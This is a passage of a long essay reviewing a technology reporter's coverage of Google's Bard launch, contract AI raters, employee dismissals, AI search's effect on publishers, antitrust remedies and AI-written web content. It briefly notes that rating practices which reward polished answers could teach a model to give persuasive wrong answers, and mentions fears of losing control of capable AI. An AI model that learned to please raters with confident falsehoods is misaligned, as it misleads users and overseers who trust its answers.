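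The case for early release is strongest when few people use the product and the company fixes problems before adding more users. But Google opened Bard to 180 countries and territories in May 2023, less than two months after what Gennai called a limited launch.

### Present harms and extreme risks

Near the end of the story, Love and Alba wrote that when Google's managers discuss ethics in public, they tend to talk about a hypothetical AI that humans cannot control instead of everyday harms that are already possible. They attributed the criticism that such talk is a form of marketing to "some in the field," but they gave no source or example for the claim about Google's managers, so that claim is their own assertion. It is close to the position of several ethics researchers in the story, who worked on bias and other present harms.

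The criticism has some merit. Warning about future AI requires little of a company and makes its products sound powerful, while testing a chatbot for dangerous diving advice can delay a launch. But Google also talked about present harms, at least when reporters asked. Three months later, it told Alba that its testing was meant to "emphasize factuality and reduce biases".

Researchers who take extreme risks seriously would say that many of them have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make today's models possible, left Google less than two weeks after Insurance Journal carried the story, so that he could speak freely about the dangers. These researchers would add that if people lost control of a very capable system, they might not get a chance to correct the mistake, so work on preventing this has to start while the danger is still hypothetical.

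The Bard story also gives them evidence, since Google launched the product over its reviewers' objections because a competitor had got ahead. A company under the same pressure might override reviewers who warn of something much worse than a wrong answer. Both groups therefore have reason to want reviewers who can stop a launch, even if they disagree about which dangers deserve the most money and attention.

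### The contractors who rated Bard's answers

In July 2023 Alba returned to a subject she had covered at Wired in 2017, the people whose hidden work improves AI. Alba (2023) reported in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* that thousands of workers at outside companies, including Appen and Accenture, were reviewing chatbot answers for Google, some for as little as $14 an hour. Six current contract workers told her that their tasks had become more numerous and more complex since ChatGPT appeared. She also obtained their instructions.

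Raters read one answer or compared two, and judged how helpful they were. The six-point guidelines covered such things as how specific, current and coherent an answer was. Some tasks had a three-minute deadline. Raters also had to look for misleading information, using only what they already knew or a "quick web search". Under the guidelines, they did not "need to perform a rigorous fact check".

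One example in the instructions was an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" that dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines treated this as a minor error, which is reasonable for a general question about a singer. Another example dealt with evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A small error there could hurt somebody, and the workers said they were judging such subjects without specific expertise.

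Google said some of the worried workers may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy. It also said ratings "don't directly impact the output" of its models and were only one of the ways it improved accuracy. That weakens the idea that a single careless rating could put a false dose in front of a patient. But Google said in the same reply that it collected ratings to improve the models, so they must have had some indirect effect. If raters reward answers that look complete and well organised, and nobody checks the facts properly at another stage, a model can learn to give more persuasive wrong answers. Alba's documents describe the rating stage but not how good Google's other checks were.

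Ed Stackhouse, an Appen worker, had warned Congress in May that the speed required of workers could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He told Alba that an automated system flagged workers for taking too long, but Google disputed this. In June Appen dismissed six workers, citing "business conditions", shortly after emailing them to offer bonuses for working longer hours. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board that the company had fired them illegally for organising. They got their jobs back before the end of the month, though this doesn't establish whether the dismissals were illegal. Appen did not answer Alba's questions.

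Google said it was "simply not the employer of any of these workers" and that its suppliers set their wages, hours and tasks. That may be legally right, but Google was the customer, and a customer can make decent pay and realistic deadlines a condition of the contract. The complaints continued, and in September 2025 The Guardian published an investigation of the "overworked, underpaid" people who train Google's AI, as Casilli (2025) noted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*.

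### A leaked memo and 28 dismissals

Alba also covered Google employees who challenged the company on other grounds. In April 2023 the engineer Luke Sernau argued in an internal document that neither Google nor OpenAI would win the AI race, because independent developers were improving open-source models quickly and cheaply. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the document on 4 May. In *‘We have no secret sauce’*, Love, Metz and Alba (2023) named Sernau as the author and reported that colleagues had shared the document thousands of times. He wanted Google to learn from outside developers and build smaller models that it could improve faster.

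The memo's popularity shows that many employees found its argument interesting, but the memo was never company policy. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, introduced it as one employee's opinion and said they disagreed with it. By late 2026 the strongest public models still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so Sernau was wrong about who would lead. But the best open models were only months behind, so he had a point about how closely others could follow.

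A year later, Google faced a dispute over who used its technology. *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest* (Alba and Love, 2024) covered protests against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide AI and cloud services to the Israeli government. Workers held a sit-in of nearly ten hours at offices in New York and California, and police arrested nine people for trespassing. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day. It said protesters had physically impeded colleagues and refused several requests to leave.

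One worker told the reporters that the protesters had obstructed nobody and had left as soon as they were asked. Police arrested nine people, so this was probably not true of everyone at the sit-in. But Google dismissed at least 19 people whom the police had not arrested, and employees said some of them had been outside the offices. Google said it had investigated each case, but it did not publish its findings. John Logan, a labour scholar at San Francisco State University, expected technology workers to argue that the legal right to act together over working conditions should also cover how customers use what they build.

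### A prize for testing GPT

Alba's main award for her Bloomberg work was for an investigation into GPT, the model behind ChatGPT. Chi Hack Night's *Auditing OpenAI's GPT for hiring bias* (2024) lists her as an author of the investigation with Leon Yin and Leonardo Nicoletti. They adapted a classic experiment in which researchers send employers nearly identical applications under different names. The reporters asked GPT to rank equally qualified candidates for the same job and found racial and gender bias in how it treated their names. Other people can repeat this test, which is an advantage over interviews with employees.

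The investigation was half of the entry that won Bloomberg the Online Journalism Awards' 2024 prize for technology reporting by a large newsroom. The other half tested the image generator Stable Diffusion, according to the awards' *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*. The Pulitzer Center's profile of Alba also lists prizes from the Deadline Club and the Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing, without naming the winning work.

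In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, Lerner called the GPT test clever but disputed the statistics behind the finding of racial bias, and argued that ChatGPT was simply bad at recruiting. In a later experiment, researchers gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral applications that differed only in names and pronouns, and the models rated women and racial minorities slightly higher, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models*. The Bloomberg test used another model and asked for rankings instead of ratings, so the later result doesn't refute it, but the bias the reporters found in GPT may not exist in every hiring tool.

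### Google's models in late 2026

Google's hurried response to ChatGPT was still hurting the company in 2026, in the opinion of one employee of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), this person said Google had neglected AI agents that write software while it rushed to defend its search business. Google denied that low morale had held back its models. Its position had improved by October, when the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its overall index, although the model was open only to selected users. Gemini 4 Neon, Google's fourth model in seven weeks, came out on 18 November and ranked third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

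The rules on releases are changing too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an AI safety framework in July, Axios reported. Google and five other companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported this month. These commitments to the White House are voluntary, and the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until the end of January. Google's reviewers could warn about Bard in 2023 but had no power to stop it, and outside auditors will change that only if their findings can delay a release.

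Artificial Analysis also takes the questions that each model failed to answer correctly and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In October 2026 the rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

These are good results on one fault that Bard's testers complained about, its confident mistakes on simple facts. But nobody ran this test on Bard before its launch, and a factual quiz doesn't test whether a chatbot's advice on landing a plane would cause a crash.

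## AI search, AI-made content and the news, 2023 to 2026

On 22 May 2023, two months after Google opened Bard to the public, a Facebook account that also posted QAnon material published a picture of a large plume of smoke and claimed it was near the Pentagon. There had been no explosion. Bloomberg's story on the hoax, which connected generative AI with Alba's earlier subject of false information, ran in the Los Angeles Times as *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023).

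The picture soon reached Twitter, where the Russian state network RT and the financial site ZeroHedge shared it with large audiences. A paid account called Bloomberg Feed, which has no connection with Bloomberg News, did the same. Twitter's blue tick had once meant that the company had checked who was behind an account, but by then people could buy one.

Just after 10 a.m. in New York, the S&P 500 share index was down about 0.3%, but it recovered quickly as news of the hoax spread. Bloomberg called this "possibly the first instance of an AI-generated image moving the market". The Washington Post's *A tweet about a Pentagon explosion was fake. It still went viral* (2023) said only that the tweet "may have" caused an 85-point drop in the Dow Jones index. The evidence for a link is the timing. Share indexes often move by 0.3% in a morning, although the quick recovery makes a coincidence less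 likely.

Nick Waters of Bellingcat, which investigates using public images and data, pointed out that a fence in the picture merged into the crowd barriers and that no other witness had posted anything. Such flaws suggest AI, but nobody had traced the picture to its maker. A fake made in ordinary photo-editing software might have done as much damage, because people were reacting to the caption and to official-looking accounts. Generative AI mainly made such a picture quicker and cheaper to produce.

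### Fewer visits from Google

Google launched AI Overviews for American users in May 2024. These AI-written summaries combine information from several websites and appear above the search links. Websites had long let Google copy their pages because it sent them visitors, who saw advertisements or bought things. A reader who is satisfied with a summary has no reason to click, so the sites that supplied the information earn nothing from that reader.

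In April 2025 Alba reported on the consequences for small publishers, in a story that The Star also ran as *Google AI search shift leaves website makers feeling ‘betrayed’* (2025). The story drew on interviews with 25 publishers and people who work with them. Morgan McBride, who runs a home-improvement site called Charleston Crafted, posed in March 2024 for a Google advertisement about how the company had helped her business. By the time the advertisement ran about a month later, her traffic from Google had fallen by more than 70%. McBride suspected that people were getting their renovation advice from Google's AI answers.

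Those dates cast doubt on her explanation. Google was testing AI answers that spring but had not yet launched them widely, so they are unlikely to have taken 70% of a site's traffic. Google had also been changing how it ranked sites, partly to remove AI-written spam, and some publishers thought these changes favoured big media brands and forums such as Reddit. When Mike Hardaker, who reviews outdoor gear, met Google staff in October 2024, he said most of the publishers there had been getting little or no traffic for over a year, which means their troubles began well before AI Overviews.

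The decline of The Planet D, a Canadian travel blog, fits the timing better. The blog lost half its traffic in the first few months after the launch and eventually 90%, and its owners stopped updating it. HouseFresh, which reviews air purifiers, shared internal figures suggesting that more people were seeing its content in AI Overviews while fewer clicked through, as one would expect if the summaries were replacing visits.

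Google said it was "misleading to make generalisations about the causes" of falling traffic based on individual examples, since seasons, readers' interests and routine ranking changes also affect it. At Bloomberg's request, the analytics firm Similarweb examined traffic to 67 small publishers' sites over two years, with at least a dozen each in fashion and lifestyle, travel, home design and cooking. Traffic fell in every category, and most in travel, where Google had recently added many AI features.

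Google objected, correctly, that 67 sites could not represent search traffic overall, but the story was about small publishers, and for them the sample is much better evidence than McBride's experience alone. The cause of the decline is harder to establish. Similarweb would say only that AI Overviews may have been a factor. A researcher would need to compare clicks on similar searches with and without a summary to separate the effect of AI Overviews from that of ranking changes. Google could publish such a comparison. It said AI Overviews sent more traffic to a wider mix of publishers, but gave no data to support this.

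Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, told Bloomberg that the company was focused on sending publishers "high-quality clicks", meaning readers who really want to visit a site. Advertising revenue at Charleston Crafted had fallen by 65%, so any gain from visitors who stayed longer or bought more had not made up for the lost clicks there. Danielle Coffey, who heads the News Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, asked why Google should decide which clicks were good.

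In October 2024, Google invited about 20 publishers to its headquarters. Its chief search scientist, Pandu Nayak, apologised but said he could not promise that their sites would recover, according to people who attended. Hardaker told Nayak that he had taken in $250,000 in 2023 and now relied on a food bank. At least three of the sites represented at the meeting later closed.

Alba (2025) also gave her own view in posts on the social network Bluesky. She wrote in March that the reporting "bears out that the health of this ecosystem is at risk", meaning the open web. In April she wrote that things didn't look good for publishers or for the quality of information online. She is concerned about quality because Google's summaries need fresh material from the sites that are closing. Bloomberg is a publisher, so it has an interest in this dispute.

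Larger publishers reported similar losses that summer. Traffic to CNN's website was down about 30% in a year, and Business Insider and HuffPost had lost around 40%, according to Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025). Reddit had more bargaining power. In September 2025 Alba and two colleagues reported that it was negotiating with Google for better payment for its data, which Google uses both to train AI and to answer searches. The small publishers had no comparable deal, although several hundred had authorised their representative, Raptive, to negotiate for them.

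In May 2026 Google went further and began turning its search box into something closer to a chatbot. Digiday's *Publishers brace themselves for the zero-click era amid Google’s AI search overhaul* quoted one publisher's head of audience as saying that the publisher no longer considered Google "a primary referrer".

### Recipes

Alba reported on a small, clear example of the conflict, Google's test of Recipe Quick View. The feature let people open a blogger's recipe inside the search results. Google paid the bloggers who took part, but Raptive, which represents them, said the payments came nowhere near covering their lost advertising. Raptive estimated that traffic to food blogs would halve if Google introduced the feature fully. The estimate was never tested, because Google ended the trial on 1 July 2025, as Love and Alba reported in *Google Ends Test of ‘Recipe Quick View’ in Search Results*.

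When Google ended its recipe pilot, it said only that it was always experimenting. Tomiko Harvey, a food blogger who had attended a Google meeting for creators in May, took the decision as a sign that the company had listened. But bloggers have little legal protection if Google writes its own version of a recipe. Derek Slater, a technology policy consultant, explained in The Star's *Google ends recipe pilot that left creators fearing web-traffic hit* (2025) that recipes count as facts, which nobody can copyright. Google can learn the usual proportions of broth and meat in a chicken soup from many blogs and put them in its own answer. Love and Alba also noted that many food bloggers had annoyed readers in recent years by putting long introductions before their recipes to rank well on Google. A short summary solves that problem for cooks.

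In November 2025 Alba and Carmen Arroyo interviewed 22 food creators for a story that Fortune ran as *AI slop recipes are taking over the internet*. Eb Gargano, who runs Easy Peasy Foodie, found that an AI-assembled version of her Christmas cake recipe gave a baking time of three to four hours at 160°C for a six-inch cake. "You'd end up with charcoal!" she said. Traffic to her turkey recipe had fallen 40% in a year, and many other creators reported drops of 30% to 80%, according to Search Engine Land. Google replied that AI Overviews were "a helpful starting point" and that people still clicked through to recipes.

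The story covered two problems that need different remedies. The first is AI slop, low-quality AI-made content that people publish in bulk. The creators complained of finding it on Pinterest, Facebook and Etsy, which can remove it through content moderation. The second is errors in AI Overviews, Google's own answers, which Google can correct or choose not to show. The cake recipe is a persuasive example because anyone who bakes can see the mistake, but it doesn't show how often Google's summaries are wrong.

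Google changed its approach to recipes again in July 2026, though food writers remained wary. AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, began putting links to recipes at the top of its responses, with the creator's name and the recipe's ratings, according to Android Authority's *Google tweaks AI Mode to highlight recipe creators* (2026).

### What the judge left Google

Publishers find it hard to refuse Google's terms because so many of their readers come through its search engine. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make it their default search engine. The US government wanted him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and possibly its Android operating system later.

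On 2 September 2025, Mehta refused both. He banned exclusive deals for Google's search engine and its Gemini AI products but let the company continue paying for prominent placement. He also ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors.

AI was central to Mehta's reasoning. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," he wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025). He thought chatbots were not close to replacing Google search but might still transform the market, so he preferred to see what competition would do. He added that judges are not economists or industry experts and should approach remedies with "humility" (Rinehart, 2025, *Google Avoids Breakup but Faces New Data Sharing Requirements*). But he rejected Google's argument that ending exclusive deals was enough. In a passage reproduced by the California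 Lawyers Association, he said ending the deals would do nothing about the advantages Google had already gained illegally.

The data-sharing order was meant to address those advantages. A search engine improves by learning what people search for and which results they choose, so the most popular one has the most data to learn from. Alba reported that Mehta had severely narrowed the government's plan. Google would have to give some competitors only a one-time snapshot of its search data, and the order left out advertising data. Critics told her this was unlikely to help rivals much. A snapshot can help a new company get started, but it goes out of date as Google keeps collecting data on new websites and changing searches.

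Alba was summarising what critics had told her when she posted that the remedies were "a missed opportunity", though this and some of her other posts about the ruling sound like her own verdict. *Google Search Remedies*, by Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had wanted stronger measures, used the same phrase. Alba attributed another criticism to Mitch Stoltz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who thought the order might matter even less than the outcome of the Microsoft antitrust case a quarter of a century earlier.

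ProMarket's *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025) supported Mehta's decision not to break up Google but found inconsistencies in how he dealt with its distribution deals. His argument about AI is reasonable for companies that compete with Google, since ChatGPT did give people another place to ask questions. That competition helps publishers less, because they can lose a visit whether the answer comes from ChatGPT or from Google. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* noted that both the 2024 ruling and the remedies went to appeal.

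### Hurricane rumours and threats

Alba also kept covering false information that people spread without much help from AI. On 18 September 2025, she, climate reporter Zahra Hirji and records specialist Jason Leopold published an investigation of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the US government's disaster relief. They used hundreds of pages of emails and other documents that Leopold had obtained through a freedom of information request.

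Hurricane Helene killed at least 250 people in September 2024, and Hurricane Milton threatened Florida soon afterwards. False rumours spread that FEMA had seized survivors' property, confiscated donations and stopped taking applications for housing help. Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, and Elon Musk, the owner of X, repeated some of these claims. Neither Musk nor the White House answered the reporters' questions.

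Carrier Management (2025), which republished the story, reports that people then published the home addresses or other private information of at least seven senior FEMA staff. Someone made a prank call that sent police in force to a rental property belonging to the agency's head, Deanne Criswell, as she was preparing to brief television viewers on Milton. Another prank sent police to the home of a senior colleague. FEMA's spokesperson, Jaclyn Rothenberg, whose job was to correct the rumours, needed federal agents to guard her home, and stopped tweeting and giving interviews because of the harassment.

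It also interrupted relief work. After reports that a man was "hunting" FEMA staff in North Carolina, Criswell ordered people inspecting homes, meeting survivors and doing search and rescue to stand down. This is the investigation's strongest evidence that threats can harm disaster victims, though the reporters did not establish how many people waited longer for help. The documents also can't show that a particular rumour led someone to make a threat. FEMA officials thought local distrust of government and weaker content moderation had helped the rumours spread.

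FEMA had hired a security company, ZeroFox, to find dangerous posts and get platforms to remove them. At the time, House Republicans led by Jim Jordan were investigating whether the government had pressured platforms to censor conservatives. After internal discussions, FEMA told ZeroFox to stop all removal requests and only monitor threats. In April 2025, under Trump, FEMA ended the contract and said it now used its parent department's own resources to protect staff.

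Jordan's concern has some merit, because a platform may find it harder to refuse a government agency than a reporter like Alba asking about a coronavirus video. But one of the posts FEMA had collected said Criswell "needs to be executed", and an agency can ask a platform to remove a threat like that without asking it to judge whether criticism of disaster relief is true. FEMA gave up both kinds of request. Melissa Ryan, a disinformation consultant, told the reporters that political attacks on officials who try to correct falsehoods were a bigger obstacle than budget cuts. Alba repeated that opinion on Bluesky and attributed it to Ryan.

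### Advertising on right-leaning podcasts

Earlier in 2025, Alba and Leon Yin studied the political influence of podcasts. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that Alba and Yin's team analysed 2,000 episodes from nine right-leaning hosts and found frequent claims that established institutions were deceiving the public.

In November, Bloomberg investigated who paid for such shows. Reporters reviewed nearly 1,000 YouTube videos from eight of the most popular right-leaning podcasts and recorded the advertisements that hosts read aloud. About three in ten advertisers used ideology to sell their products, and 91% of the videos contained at least one advertisement with a political message, according to Sounds Profitable, which covers the podcast business.

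NextDraft's *In Pod We Trust* lists some of the products, including Republican Red wine and sportswear from XX-XY Athletics, which campaigns against transgender athletes in women's sport. Companies selling "alternative health" supplements used Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s slogan.

These advertisements are persuasive because they come from a host listeners already trust, and they give companies a reason to sponsor hosts who keep their audiences politically engaged. But a political advertisement isn't necessarily false, and the reporters did not test whether any of them changed listeners' opinions. All eight shows leaned right, so the figures can't show whether left-leaning hosts sell products the same way. Sounds Profitable pointed out that the business model was not new, since the conspiracy site InfoWars had long attracted such companies.

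### A forecast for 2026

In December 2025, Nieman Lab, a site about the future of journalism, published Alba's prediction, *In 2026, AI will outwrite humans*. She wrote that AI-written content would "outpace what humans produce", including in the mainstream places where people search, scroll and learn. She argued, mostly on economic grounds, that companies were subsidising AI to build habits before charging what it really cost, so users could produce endless text for almost nothing. She expected the surplus to spread readers' attention thin.

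The best available test is a study by Graphite, a digital marketing agency, which Axios reported in May 2026 in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*. Graphite randomly sampled 55,400 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and counted only articles and listicles of at least 100 words published from January 2020 to March 2026. It ran them through three detection tools, Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, and classified an article as primarily AI-generated if most of its text appeared to be AI-written or AI-assisted.

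The AI share reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two. Since early 2025 it has stayed around half. The amount of AI writing had therefore almost matched the amount of human writing before Alba made her forecast, and it had not exceeded it by March 2026.

Small errors matter because the shares are so close. In an earlier study of 65,000 pages, Graphite used the detector Surfer, which wrongly marked 4.2% of human articles as AI-generated and missed 0.6% of AI-generated ones, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*. At those rates, if Surfer marks 52% of a sample as AI-generated, the true share is about 50%. Graphite measured the 0.6% rate on articles it had made with one older model, GPT-4o, so Surfer may miss more text from newer models. Using three detectors reduces the risk that one detector's errors will determine the result, but all three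 can still have trouble classifying an article that a person drafted and a chatbot rewrote.

Graphite's sample may understate the human-written share of the whole web because some paywalled sites, whose articles are probably mostly human-written, block Common Crawl. In a September comment, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) warned that 50% might be too low for the AI share because people mix their own writing with AI's in so many ways. The comment discussed the same Graphite studies and had no newer count.

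Graphite's figures count most against the part of Alba's forecast about mainstream channels. In a separate study in 2025, it found that people had written 86% of the articles ranking in Google Search and 82% of those cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity. But Graphite did not count AI Overviews, chatbot replies or social media posts, and Alba wrote about "content" in general. If chatbot replies count, AI probably produces more text than people now. For published articles, the evidence up to March suggests that AI and people produce about the same number.

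Alba said in December 2025 that she would be on leave until mid-2026. As of 18 September 2026, the recipe story was still the latest on her author page at Fortune, which republishes some of Bloomberg's work. That is weak evidence about whether she has returned, because the page also lists nothing between July 2024 and November 2025, when she published the investigations of small publishers and FEMA.
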